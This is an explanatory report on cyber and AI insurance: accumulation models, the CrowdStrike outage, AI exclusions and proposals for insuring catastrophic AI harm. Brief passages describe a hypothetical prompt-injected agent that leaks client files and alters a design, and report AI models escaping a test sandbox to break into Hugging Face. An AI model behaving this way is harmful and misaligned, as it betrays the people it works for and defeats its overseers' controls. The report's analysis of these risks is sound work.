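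But these prices are for the risks that insurers still cover. The broker Aon told the Treasury that insurers increasingly exclude or tightly limit cover for widespread infrastructure failures and state attacks that impair a country. Cheap reinsurance for other losses is weak evidence that anyone would cover these events.

The case for a backstop is therefore strongest for the attacks that insurers exclude and weak for ordinary ransomware. Congress would also need to require insurers to offer cover for the excluded attacks in return for federal support, as it did for terrorism in 2002. Otherwise insurers could keep their exclusions and receive cheap protection for risks they already insure.

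## Cyber catastrophe scenarios and the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

Whether private insurers can manage without a cyber backstop depends partly on how much a single failure could cost them. Few such failures have occurred, so most estimates come from accumulation models, which simulate a failure at a widely used technology supplier and calculate how much insurers would owe. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike software update gave insurers a chance to compare those models with a real outage.

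### From a shared supplier to an insured loss

Insurers can limit their exposure to truck bombs by drawing circles on a map. Cyber losses build up among firms that share a cloud provider, a security program or an AI model, wherever those firms are. Lloyd's and AIR Worldwide's *Cloud Down* (2018), which covers 12.4 million American businesses, estimates the losses roughly like this:

1. Find out which firms use a particular cloud provider.
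2. Assume that the provider fails, and decide how long its services take to return.
3. Estimate what each firm loses, allowing for any backup plan.
4. Apply the terms of the firm's insurance policy. These include a limit and a waiting period, which is the length of interruption the firm must bear before cover starts.
5. Add up the payments.

Most insurers struggled to begin because they didn't ask customers which cloud providers they used. A common shortcut was to assume that a provider with 30% of the market served 30% of the insurer's customers. AIR tested this shortcut with Dyn, an internet company that had about 4% of its market and suffered an outage in 2016. AIR repeatedly drew 100 companies at random and counted how many were Dyn customers. Only about a fifth of the samples contained exactly four, and another fifth contained six or more.

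AIR instead used outside data, such as companies' internet records and the technologies they mention in job adverts, to link firms to their providers. For one hypothetical insurer and an outage of 12 to 24 hours, the market-share method gave an average loss of $177 million and the more detailed method $124 million. AIR chose the portfolio with the largest difference between the two methods among those it ran, so most insurers' errors would probably be smaller. The outside data still have a serious gap, because they can show that a manufacturer uses Amazon's cloud but not whether it runs the factory there or just a website.

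To get around this, AIR estimated each firm's daily loss from its revenue:

loss per day = daily revenue × share of revenue from online business × gross profit margin

Online business makes up about 61% of American manufacturers' sales, so a manufacturer with daily revenue of $1 million and a 30% margin would lose about $183,000 a day. AIR assumes these losses begin after 12 hours, because the manufacturer can sell from stock until then.

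Backup plans reduce the loss. Suppose a firm loses $100,000 a day when its cloud provider is down. The provider is down for five days, and after two days the firm starts a backup plan that cuts the daily loss by 40%. The firm loses $200,000 in the first two days and $180,000 in the next three. If its losses then fall steadily to zero over one more day, it loses another $30,000, for a total of $410,000.

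The formula's weakest part is probably the share of revenue from online business, which counts any order that arrives electronically. A car parts maker might receive all its orders that way and still have enough of a backlog to keep working for a week. Manufacturers account for 58% of the losses in the study's main scenario, so counting orders this way could make the total much too high.

### Seven hours or nine

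Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, and 300 of them rely on the same cloud provider. Each of the 300 loses $10,000 for every hour the provider is down. Each policy has an eight-hour waiting period, no other deductible, and a $1 million limit.

Many policies have an eight-hour waiting period, and the insurer pays only for the hours after it. Other insurers, including Coalition, cover the interruption from the beginning once it has lasted longer than the waiting period.

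| Length of outage | Firms' losses | Insurer pays for hours after the eighth | Insurer pays from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | $21 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| 9 hours | $27 million | $3 million | $27 million |
| 24 hours | $72 million | $48 million | $72 million |
| 5 days | $360 million | $300 million | $300 million |

Lengthening the outage from seven hours to nine increases the firms' losses by less than a third, but the insurer goes from owing nothing to owing $3 million or $27 million. After five days every policy has reached its limit, so the waiting period no longer affects what the insurer owes.

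The *Cloud Down* model's results follow the same pattern. Raising the waiting period from 8 to 24 hours reduces insurers' losses by 37% if the largest provider is down for 12 to 24 hours, but by only 8% if it is down for 5.5 to 11 days. Even a 24-hour waiting period doesn't eliminate claims from the shorter outage, because many firms need several more days to recover.

### What the published scenarios measure

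These are the central estimates from *Cloud Down* for a total failure of the largest cloud provider in the United States, with an eight-hour waiting period:

| Length of outage | Firms' losses | Claims if every firm had cyber cover | Claims at actual take-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 24 hours | $5.9 billion | $4.8 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 3 to 6 days | $14.7 billion | $12.7 billion | $2.8 billion |
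| 5.5 to 11 days | $23.8 billion | $19.9 billion | $4.2 billion |

In the middle row, almost $10 billion of the loss is uninsured because companies had no cyber cover, while waiting periods and limits remove only $2 billion. Low take-up protected insurers far more than their policy terms did, and that protection shrinks as they sell more cover. In the Treasury's 2026 data-centre scenario, insurers' combined estimate for cyber policies was $12.9 billion, nearly five times the $2.8 billion here, and American cyber premiums had grown by a similar multiple.

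*Cloud Down* doesn't estimate how likely any of these outages is, but it reviews 74 outages at four large providers between 2009 and 2015. The longest lasted three and a half days. Only two affected a provider's operations worldwide, neither for more than about half a day, so the review contains no precedent for a worldwide outage of three to six days. AIR describes an outage of more than a week as extreme but not impossible, an opinion that neither an insurer nor its regulator can check.

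An earlier study by Lloyd's and the analytics firm Cyence, from July 2017, estimated the losses from a global cloud shutdown at $53 billion, according to eWeek's *Cloud Outage Could Cause $19 Billion in Losses, Lloyd's Estimates*. The 2017 study covered Britain, Canada and the European Union as well as the United States, so the two totals aren't directly comparable.

The best-known figure is much larger. Lloyd's (2023) published a scenario with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies in which hackers disrupt a major financial payments system and the world economy loses $3.5 trillion of GDP over five years. That total includes $1.1 trillion in the United States and $470 billion in China, and it counts the effects of disrupted supply chains and weaker consumer confidence. World output is roughly $100 trillion a year, so the loss would be less than 1% of output over the five years.

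The $3.5 trillion is an average of three versions of the attack, according to *Counting the economic cost* from Lloyd's. The mildest would cost $2.2 trillion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Economy Could Lose $3.5trn in Systemic Cyber-Attack*. Lloyd's acknowledges that nobody has ever seen attacks like these.

Insurers would pay only a small part of a $3.5 trillion loss from a cyber attack. Insurance Journal's *Major Cyber Attack Could Cost Global Economy $3.5 Trillion* (2023) puts worldwide cyber premiums at about $9.2 billion in 2022. A café that loses customers because people feel poorer has no cyber claim, and a bank can't collect more than its policy limit. An insurer therefore can't use the $3.5 trillion figure to decide how much capital to hold, though it may help a government decide how much to spend on protecting payments systems.

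### The faulty update of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike, an American security company, makes a program called Falcon that watches computers for signs of hacking. Almost 60% of Fortune 500 companies were customers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a routine Falcon update with a flaw that made Windows computers crash.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update and released a fix within about an hour, according to Guy Carpenter's *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024). By then about 8.5 million computers had crashed. Many couldn't start up properly to receive the fix, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled or delayed more than 7,000 flights over several days, and the outage disrupted hospitals, shops and banks.

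Falcon could do so much damage because it has privileged access to the operating system, which most programs lack. That access and its frequent automatic updates help it stop new attacks quickly. CyberCube's *Five lessons from the CrowdStrike outage* notes that a precaution against everyday attacks can also expose a firm to a rare, widespread failure. An insurer that offers discounts for such software may therefore have fewer ordinary claims but greater accumulation.

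### Estimates in the first weeks

Several companies published loss estimates within about two weeks, and they didn't all measure the same thing:

| Estimate from | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Parametrix | Direct losses of Fortune 500 companies, except Microsoft | $5.4 billion |
| Guidewire | Economic losses | $1 billion to $3 billion |
| Parametrix | Insured part of the Fortune 500 losses | $0.54 billion to $1.08 billion |
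| CyberCube | Insured losses worldwide, standalone cyber policies | $0.4 billion to $1.5 billion |
| Guy Carpenter | Insured losses worldwide, cyber policies | $0.3 billion to $1 billion |
| Verisk | Insured losses, cyber policies | At least $0.25 billion |

Parametrix, which insures cloud outages, started with the companies' lost revenue and extra expenses. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* gives Parametrix's breakdown, in which healthcare lost $1.94 billion, finance $1.15 billion and airlines $0.86 billion. Parametrix then assumed insurance would cover 10% to 20% of these losses, according to Artemis' *Parametrix estimates CrowdStrike insured losses at between $540m and $1.08bn*. The estimate leaves out smaller and foreign companies, although Artemis presents it as covering the whole insurance industry. Digital Watch's *Cyber insurers emerge as winners amid recent CrowdStrike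 IT outage* cites a figure of about $15 billion for total damage, most of it uninsured.

Guy Carpenter, a reinsurance broker, took simulated events from existing cyber models and adjusted them to match the reach and length of the real outage. It counted only lost income, because nobody had stolen or encrypted any data. CyberCube, a modelling firm, found that the outage closely resembled two scenarios already in its model, one where the operating system fails on office computers and one where it fails on servers. Carrier Management reported that Verisk surveyed insurers and others in the market.

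Encouragingly, the modellers had already imagined something like this outage. But their estimates still had wide ranges, even though the cause, date and technical details were public. Reinsurance News quotes the insurer Coalition's estimate of at most $0.96 billion for American policyholders, before coverage limitations. If fewer of their systems had crashed than Coalition assumed, the estimate would fall to $0.27 billion or lower. The least certain input was the number of affected customers, which insurers would also most need to know in a worse catastrophe.

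Policy wording added to the uncertainty. Some cyber policies cover lost income only after an attack, so a firm with such a policy needs "system failure" cover to claim for an accident. If the crash happened at a supplier, the firm also needs an extension called contingent business interruption. Insurers often cap either kind of cover below the policy's main limit.

### What insurers ended up paying

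Beazley, one of the largest cyber insurers, soon found that few customers were making claims. Its chief executive, Adrian Cox, said Beazley had received only a small fraction of the notices that followed some less famous failures in the previous two years, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Beazley rides CrowdStrike easy street on below-par notifications* (2024). Argenta reports that Beazley left its expected loss ratio for the year unchanged. A year later, industry sources in Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike's outage, one year on* described the outage's financial effect on cyber insurers as negligible.

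No final total for the claims seems to be public, but American loss ratios provide a rough check on the estimates. A $1 billion loss for American cyber insurers in 2024 would have added 14 percentage points to their loss ratio. The ratio was only about four points higher than in 2022, and falling prices could explain that rise. The figures leave out some foreign insurers that cover large American companies. Even so, the lower estimates look more accurate than Cox's own early forecast of a loss in the low single-digit billions, which Insurance Insider reported in *Microsoft/CrowdStrike industry loss likely in low single-digit billions*.

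Waiting periods were one reason so few claims were made. They typically ran from 4 to 12 hours, so a firm that repaired its computers the same morning had nothing to claim. In Lowenstein Sandler's *The Impact of the 2024 CrowdStrike Incident on Cyber Insurance*, a lawyer argues that many American companies had no valid claim because the fix was available before they opened for business. That is probably right for offices whose computers were off overnight, but it doesn't apply to an airline that was still repairing crashed machines three days later.

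Luck also helped limit insured losses. Guy Carpenter estimates that the outage affected less than 1% of companies with cyber insurance. If the repair had required a new program that took two days to write, many more of those companies would have passed their waiting periods.

### If the update had been an attack

CrowdStrike's customers still had their data once their computers were running again. After a malicious attack, insurers might also have to pay to investigate the breach, restore files, notify the people whose data was stolen, and negotiate with extortionists. Guy Carpenter rated nearly all these costs as very low or absent in the CrowdStrike outage, so the outage provides hardly any evidence of how large they could become.

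Guy Carpenter estimates that ransomware that hit a widely used operating system could cause $600 million to $2 billion of insurable losses, twice its range for the CrowdStrike outage. That seems low, given that NotPetya cost insurers more than $3 billion in 2017, when far fewer firms had cyber policies. Most of that loss fell under silent cover, which property insurers have since excluded, but cyber insurers have also sold much more cover since then. If a government were behind the attack, war exclusions might reduce what insurers owed and leave their customers to bear more of the loss.

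Guy Carpenter also thinks insurers should worry more about medium-sized events, which it calls "Kitty Cats". It counts five between May 2023 and the summer of 2024, including CrowdStrike and the attack on the American payments processor Change Healthcare. None did insurers much harm on its own, but several in one year could together cost more than 10% of the industry's premiums. Insurers had mostly expected a loss of that size to come from one enormous event. Models are also less helpful for medium-sized events, because the main models' estimates differ more for these than for the largest catastrophes.

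### Amazon in 2025 and the outages of November 2026

On 20 October 2025 a fault in Amazon's cloud region in northern Virginia disrupted apps and websites around the world. Amazon restored services in stages over about 15 hours. Accumulation models also assume a staged recovery, but over days. Two firms with the same policy, including an eight-hour waiting period, could therefore have had different results, depending on which Amazon services they used. Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre has since warned that a cloud outage could cost the British economy more than £1 billion, and Insurance Day's *UK cloud service outage event loss could reach £1.7bn* gives the upper estimate.

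In November 2026 several large organisations had outages within a week. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, list the main ones:

- On 11 November a hidden defect in a network fix interrupted Microsoft's email and office software worldwide.
- On 13 November a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours.
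- On 16 November a software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase.
- On 17 November Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) all had problems.

The American government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. If the outages were unrelated, an insurer would treat them as separate events, and each customer would face a new waiting period for each one. Even if its policy covered failures at the aviation authority, an airline with an eight-hour waiting period might have had no claim for the four-hour grounding, although the delays lasted longer.

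The outages may still have had something in common. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the NSA's outage on urgent repairs to flaws in PHP, a programming language many websites use. AI had recently helped find those flaws. When AI finds a serious flaw in common software, thousands of organisations may install the same repair within days, and a mistake in that repair could disrupt them all at once, as CrowdStrike's update did. Delaying the repair gives hackers more time to use the flaw, so insurers can't remove this risk by telling customers to wait.

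### Catastrophe bonds for cyber losses

Some insurers pass part of their largest possible cyber losses to investors through catastrophe bonds, as Pool Re does for terrorism. According to the Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry research group, AXIS, Beazley, Chubb and Swiss Re issued four bonds totaling $415 million in late 2023 that any large institution could buy.

Three of the four bonds have an indemnity trigger, so they pay according to the insurer's own claims. Swiss Re's $50 million bond depends on an estimate of losses across the whole industry by PERILS, a company that compiles such figures. An indemnity trigger matches the insurer's losses more closely, but investors have to trust the insurer to choose its customers carefully and may wait years for the final total. With an industry trigger, the insurer could suffer a large loss and receive nothing because its competitors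 lost little. The insurer and investors also need to agree in advance whose estimate counts, because estimates of the same event can vary widely. The highest early estimates of the CrowdStrike losses were several times the lowest.

In December 2025 Beazley issued a $300 million cyber catastrophe bond, its largest so far, which brought its outstanding cyber bonds to $670 million (Gallin, 2025, *Beazley closes $300m cyber catastrophe bond*). Artemis reports that the bond has an indemnity trigger and covers losses above $1 billion from a single event.

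No cyber catastrophe bond seems to have paid out. In July 2024 Artemis expected the CrowdStrike outage not to affect any of the bonds then in force if insured losses stayed below $1.5 billion, which they almost certainly did. Investors have therefore collected several years of interest without a serious test of the risk, much like the buyers of Pool Re's bond.

Bonds of this kind also give an insurer little protection against a series of medium-sized losses. Suppose a bond covers losses between $1 billion and $1.3 billion from any one event. A single $1.2 billion attack would cost the bondholders $200 million. Three separate attacks of $500 million each would cost the insurer $1.5 billion, and the bondholders would pay nothing. To cover a series of attacks like this, the insurer would need a bond or reinsurance contract based on its total losses for the year, and investors would probably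 charge more for it because it would pay out more often.

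## AI losses: silent cover, exclusions and new policies

Businesses often can't tell which of their insurance policies would cover a mistake by an AI system, although after two decades of disputes most can find out which one covers a cyberattack.

Suppose an engineering firm uses an AI agent, a program that can read files and send emails without a person approving each step. An attacker hides instructions in a document that the agent reads, a trick known as prompt injection. The agent sends clients' confidential files to the attacker and changes a figure in the design of a balcony, which later collapses and injures a visitor. Investors then sue the directors, who had praised the firm's AI safeguards. The firm might claim under four policies:

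| Policy | Claim | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Cost of responding to the leak | Did anyone gain "unauthorised access", if the agent had permission to open the files? |
| Professional liability | Client's cost of replacing the balcony | Does the policy cover work by an AI system that the firm built itself? |
| Directors' and officers' liability | Investors' lawsuit | Did the directors know that their statements were false? |
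| General liability | Visitor's injury | Does the policy have an AI exclusion, and did the injury "arise out of" AI? |

Chubb expects many AI incidents to look like familiar claims, such as those for fraud, negligent advice or injury. That is probably right, but each insurer in this example could still argue that another should pay.

A policy that neither names nor excludes AI may still cover losses involving it, which insurers call "silent AI". Silent cyber disputes usually concern whether an ordinary loss, such as a fire, is still covered when a hacker caused it. Leung and colleagues point out that AI can play several roles in a loss. It can be the cause, as when it introduces an error into a balcony design. It can be a tool, as when fraudsters used it to imitate executives of the engineering company Arup on a video call and stole $25 million. It can be a failed product, such as a diagnostic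 program that misses tumours, or it can be incidental to the loss, such as a chatbot that corrected the spelling in a negligent report.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) concludes that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is silent and unpriced. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells policies that cover AI explicitly.

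In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, security specialists then advised companies to check how their insurance policies define "user". If the word means only employees and contractors, a company may have no cover for what its own AI agent does.

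### The new exclusions

In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for directors', professional and fiduciary liability policies. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* quotes the exclusion, which removes cover for claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone. The exclusion lists chatbots' promises, products that contain AI, and a company's failure to spot content that someone else made with AI. A company that uses no AI could therefore lose cover for a claim arising from a fraudster's use of it.

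CSIS warns that a plaintiff's lawyer could remove a defendant's cover under this wording just by mentioning AI. But plaintiffs usually want the defendant to be insured, so they have a reason to leave AI out of the complaint if they can.

Exclusions from Verisk could affect far more businesses. Its Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafted the terrorism exclusions of 2002, writes the standard wording for most American general liability policies. Since January 2026 insurers have been able to add three optional clauses, which Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, summarises:

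| Clause | Type of policy | What it excludes if it arises from generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only, which includes defamation |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

In the balcony example, the insurer could use CG 40 47, but not CG 40 48, to refuse the visitor's injury claim. Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* warns that CG 40 47 may apply even if AI was only one of several causes.

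The definition of generative AI is also open to dispute. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, defines it as a machine-learning system with "the ability to create content or responses". A chatbot clearly qualifies. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a factory's AI vision system that approves a whole run of defective products. That system may only answer "pass" or "fail", and a court would have to decide whether this counts as creating a response.

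Nobody seems to know how many businesses have these exclusions. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of large insurers' requests by April. In 2002, by contrast, regulators had bargained ISO down to a narrower terrorism exclusion. But insurers may not use the exclusions they file, and AIG said it had no current plans to apply its own. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force by August. According to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a co-founder of Testudo, which sells AI insurance, had predicted that 95% of insurers would adopt Verisk's clauses immediately, but that looks much too high so far.

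In July 2026 Verisk confirmed that it was also working on exclusions for AI agents.

### Policies that cover AI explicitly

Munich Re sold its first AI policy in 2018, for a model that detects fraud. The insurer's aiSure product can back a performance guarantee that a software company gives its customers.

Suppose the company guarantees that its model will catch 98% of attempted fraud at a bank, measured by value. Criminals attempt $50 million of fraud in a year, and the model catches only 95%. The bank loses $2.5 million, $1.5 million more than the guarantee allows, and Munich Re covers the excess without anyone having to prove negligence. These numbers are made up, and a real guarantee might define the loss differently.

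Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that before selling cover, the insurer reviews how the developers trained the model and how they monitor it, then estimates from past results how likely it is to underperform. Such an estimate is possible for a bank's fraud model because the model makes thousands of decisions and the bank soon learns which were wrong. Munich Re says AI insurance suits frequent, small losses. It has partly avoided the lack of loss data by choosing risks that produce data quickly, though its estimates still depend on future fraud resembling past fraud.

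Some versions of the cover have a vaguer trigger. For banks that use AI to value homes, Munich Re offers to pay for mistakes that a human valuer would not have made, so someone would have to judge what a human would have done.

Newer policies cover lawsuits as well as poor performance. In April 2025, Armilla and the Lloyd's insurer Chaucer announced a policy that pays legal costs and damages when an AI system doesn't work as intended, for example because it makes something up (Armilla, 2025). AIUC followed in July with cover for harm caused by AI agents. According to Fortune (2025), auditors try to make an agent leak data or act dangerously, and a safer agent can get better terms.

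| | Available since | What triggers payment | Highest reported limit | Check before sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's aiSure | 2018 | Usually, performance below an agreed level | €15 million, through the insurer Mosaic | Review of the model and its past results |
| Armilla | 2025 | Liability for an AI system's errors | $25 million | Independent assessment of the system |
| AIUC | 2025 | Harm by an AI agent | $50 million | Audit that tries to make the agent fail |

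These limits are small next to the largest AI losses. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, thirty times the most cover AIUC offers one customer.

AIUC's testing is more thorough than the questionnaires that cyber insurers relied on. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, reports that its certification involved more than 5,000 simulated attacks. But even if an agent passed 5,000 independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.06% at the usual 95% confidence level, or 600 failures in a million conversations. The rate with ordinary customers might be lower, because most of them aren't trying to trick the agent. The tests are less useful for estimating how much the worst failure would cost.

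Testudo, which began selling cover in January 2026, advertises that it doesn't require time-consuming audits. Competition had already ended most such checks in cyber insurance.

### How much AI risk insurers say they cover

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance items: 14 AI products, six ordinary types of policy and six sets of exclusions. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations and settled disagreements by discussion.

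| Insurers' public position | Combinations | Share of those with a position |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | 243 | 52.7% |
| Silent or unclear | 127 | 27.5% |
| Excluded | 91 | 19.7% |
| No position found | 969 | – |

The coders relied on public material such as product pages and regulatory filings, because insurers rarely publish their full contracts. They counted hallucination as covered if a product page named it, even though the contract might remove much of that cover. Leung and colleagues therefore treat the 52.7% as an upper bound.

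The percentages also depend heavily on a few items. AIUC's policy and one cyber endorsement from Coalition account for 85 of the 243 "covered" results. The coders applied Verisk's exclusions to only three threats but Berkley's to 39. If they had read Verisk's wording as broadly as Berkley's, the number of exclusions would have risen from 91 to 127.

Leung and colleagues sort the threats into four tiers:

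1. Several insurers say they cover threats such as hallucination, copyright infringement and model drift, which is a gradual loss of accuracy as the world changes.
2. Ordinary policies may silently cover others, such as employees' unauthorised use of AI tools.
3. Some insurers exclude threats that others are willing to cover.
4. A few threats don't fit ordinary private insurance at all.

They put three risks in the fourth tier. The first is agents that can read private data, take in untrusted documents and send messages to outsiders. Such agents are open to prompt injection by design, so the owner should remove one of those abilities before looking for insurance. The second is companies lying about their AI, which is included because insurers have long refused to cover deliberate misrepresentation. The third is dependence on a few AI providers, the only one of the three that they consider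 a new problem for insurers.

Insurers' offers don't closely match reported AI incidents. In a companion study of 3,054 incidents, the same team found none involving model drift, which seven products cover. Deepfake fraud was the most common recent type, but only three products cover it. Drift may be under-reported because a model that slowly gets worse rarely makes the news, but insurers also have good reason to prefer a risk they can measure.

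### Dependence on a few model providers

Three companies supply the AI models behind more than 80% of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said that insurers can afford a very large loss at one company, but can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once.

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 AI liability policies for $50,000 a year each, and a quarter of its customers use the same model. An update makes the model give bad advice, and one in five of those customers faces a $2 million claim. The insurer owes $100 million, or two years of premiums. Testing each customer's system before the update wouldn't have prevented these losses.

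Insurers already faced a similar problem with cloud providers and CrowdStrike, so it is less new than Leung and colleagues suggest. But a faulty model may be harder to notice than a crashed computer. A hiring model could reject suitable applicants for months before anyone detected a pattern, and the claims could fall under policies from different years. Insurers and their customers would then have to agree on whether the rejections were all one event.

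An insurer that pays such claims could recover little from the provider. OpenAI's standard business terms, which CSIS quotes, cap its liability at what the customer paid OpenAI in the previous twelve months. If a customer paid $100,000 and its insurer covers a $2 million claim, the insurer could normally recover no more than $100,000. Copyright claims are an exception, because the main providers promise to protect their business customers against them.

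Despite the 80% figure, one fault would not necessarily affect most businesses, because each provider offers several models, and customers give them different tasks and check the models' work in different ways. CrowdStrike's outage also cost insurers less than many had feared. Still, Leung and colleagues found no public product designed to cover losses that build up across many insurers. Even Trout and colleagues, who want much more AI insurance, advise insurers to exclude failures at model providers for now, so a business with explicit AI cover could still be uninsured when its provider fails.

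### Comparison with cyber insurance

| | Cyber | AI |
|---|---|---|
| First dedicated policy | 1997 | 2018 |
| First widely available standard exclusion | 2003, for ships and energy | 2026, for general liability |
| Billion-dollar loss under silent cover | NotPetya, 2017 | None known |
| Lloyd's order to end silent cover | 2019 | None yet |

For both cyber and AI, a dedicated policy came before the standard exclusion. People in the industry often say the reverse, that insurers excluded cyber first and sold it separately afterwards, and are now doing the same with AI. Most AI liability products did arrive at about the same time as the exclusions.

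Lyons thinks the pattern seen in cyber insurance is repeating faster with AI. Counting from the first policy for each risk, the standard exclusion took eight years for AI, two more than for cyber. But few businesses used generative AI before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and Verisk's exclusions were available just over three years later.

Insurers also introduced the AI exclusions without first suffering a loss like September 11 or NotPetya, or receiving an order from Lloyd's. CSIS wants regulators to set a deadline for insurers to end silent AI cover, as do Trout and colleagues. The Lloyd's precedent suggests that most insurers would respond to a short deadline by excluding AI risks.

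### Prudence or a brake on adoption?

Insurers have good reason to be cautious. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re found in February 2026 that general liability insurers don't model or price AI risk, so they may be covering much more than they intend. The cumulative number of US lawsuits over generative AI rose almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, although from a small base. In *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, Darryl Smith of the law firm Clyde & Co presents Verisk's clauses as a step towards defining and pricing the risk.

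CSIS argues that for many businesses, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited, and that exclusions will slow the adoption of AI. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed auditors for AI systems, sponsored the research, which recommends such auditors. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argue instead that fears about insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, since existing policies already pay some AI claims and a dedicated market is likely to grow.

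There is little direct evidence of a slowdown. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they feared errors and malfunctions. Those leaders might have been just as cautious with full insurance. Business spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300% in 2025, though most of the exclusions came later.

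The argument is more convincing for firms that must show proof of insurance to win work. Gallagher warns that CG 40 47 could affect whether a construction company's bid meets a client's requirements. A builder that uses a chatbot to draft its schedules might lose a contract because of the clause. A shop might not notice the clause until someone sues over an advert that a chatbot wrote.

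## Proposals to insure catastrophic AI harm

The largest AI liability policies reported so far pay up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues also want to insure losses of hundreds of billions of dollars, for example from an AI-assisted bioterrorist attack or an AI system that escapes its developer's control. They don't expect ordinary insurers to supply most of the money. Their plan, like several others, borrows from nuclear insurance, which also had to cover disasters that had never happened.

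### The nuclear precedent

In the 1950s American utilities were reluctant to build nuclear plants because they couldn't get affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required them to carry liability insurance and promised government money for larger losses. Insurers formed a pool, American Nuclear Insurers, to sell the cover. Congress added another layer in 1975, so compensation for an accident now comes from three sources:

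1. The pool's policy pays roughly the first $500 million.
2. The country's nuclear plant operators together pay roughly the next $13 billion. They owe nothing for this layer until an accident happens.
3. The government covers losses above that.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) treats nuclear power as the closest parallel to advanced AI. According to the paper, the US Price-Anderson Act caps nuclear liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry. If damage exceeds the cap, victims can't sue for the rest, so they would depend on the government. The Paris Convention, an international treaty on nuclear liability, has three layers of compensation. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), these are at least €700 million from private insurers, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member states together.

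Nuclear insurers have made steady profits. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, takes this as a sign that they can price rare disasters, but Sasria was also profitable until the riots of 2021. Trout also cites a 1981 study by Chernick and colleagues, which is better evidence. They inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation. A government report had estimated once in 20,000 years, and later accident data fitted the insurers' figure better. But premiums also cover expenses, the cost of capital and a margin for ambiguity, so insurers may have been cautious rather than well informed. The study also appeared two years after the Three Mile Island accident, which may have raised insurers' estimates.

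### Making developers liable

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposes similar rules for the developers of the most advanced AI models. A developer would be liable for any "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have.

Liability would be strict, so victims wouldn't have to prove that the developer was careless. It would also be exclusive, so they could sue the developer but not, for example, a hospital that used its model. Without exclusive liability, one disaster could trigger the policies of the developer, the hospital and dozens of other firms, and insurers would have to hold capital for all of those policies.

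The third feature is a cap on liability. Trout argues that a cap need not favor developers, because bankruptcy already limits what a company can pay. A developer worth $50 billion loses the same amount whether it causes $60 billion of harm or $600 billion. If the law set the cap well above the company's worth and required insurance, the developer would bear more of the expected cost than it does now. Trout suggests that a cap much above, say, $200 billion would probably make developers scale back their work rather than take more care.

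Compulsory insurance also helps counter developers' overconfidence. The developer that most underestimates the danger is likely to move fastest, and a premium would make it pay now for a loss it doesn't expect.

But nobody could buy $200 billion of cover. Trout concludes from conversations with insurers that a few might sell up to a few hundred million dollars of cover, for 6% to 10% of the limit, and that much more than $500 million would probably be unavailable. At 8%, cover of $200 billion would cost $16 billion a year. That rate, like the highest terrorism rates of 2002, is roughly the cost of holding a dollar of capital for every dollar of cover, so insurers seem to regard an AI catastrophe as a single large bet that they can't spread.

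The 2025 article proposes a more modest requirement of about $2 billion or more for each of a few leading developers, covering only named kinds of catastrophe. Developers couldn't use captive insurers to meet it, because captives have little reason to question their owners' plans. If insurers wouldn't sell the cover, the government could encourage developers to insure one another, and threaten to make insurers form a pool if they didn't.

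### A mutual, bonds and a government layer

Trout and colleagues favour a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Their model is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which American utilities founded after Three Mile Island. To buy its policies, a utility must belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares what it learns. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and two top executives lost their jobs. An AI mutual could put similar pressure on its members if rival developers agreed to let a common inspector examine their work.

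Catastrophe bonds could bring in outside investors. As AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains, a separate company would hold their money in safe assets while the developer paid the investors a regular coupon. If a defined AI catastrophe occurred, the money would go towards the losses. Regulators could make such bonds a condition of a developer's licence.

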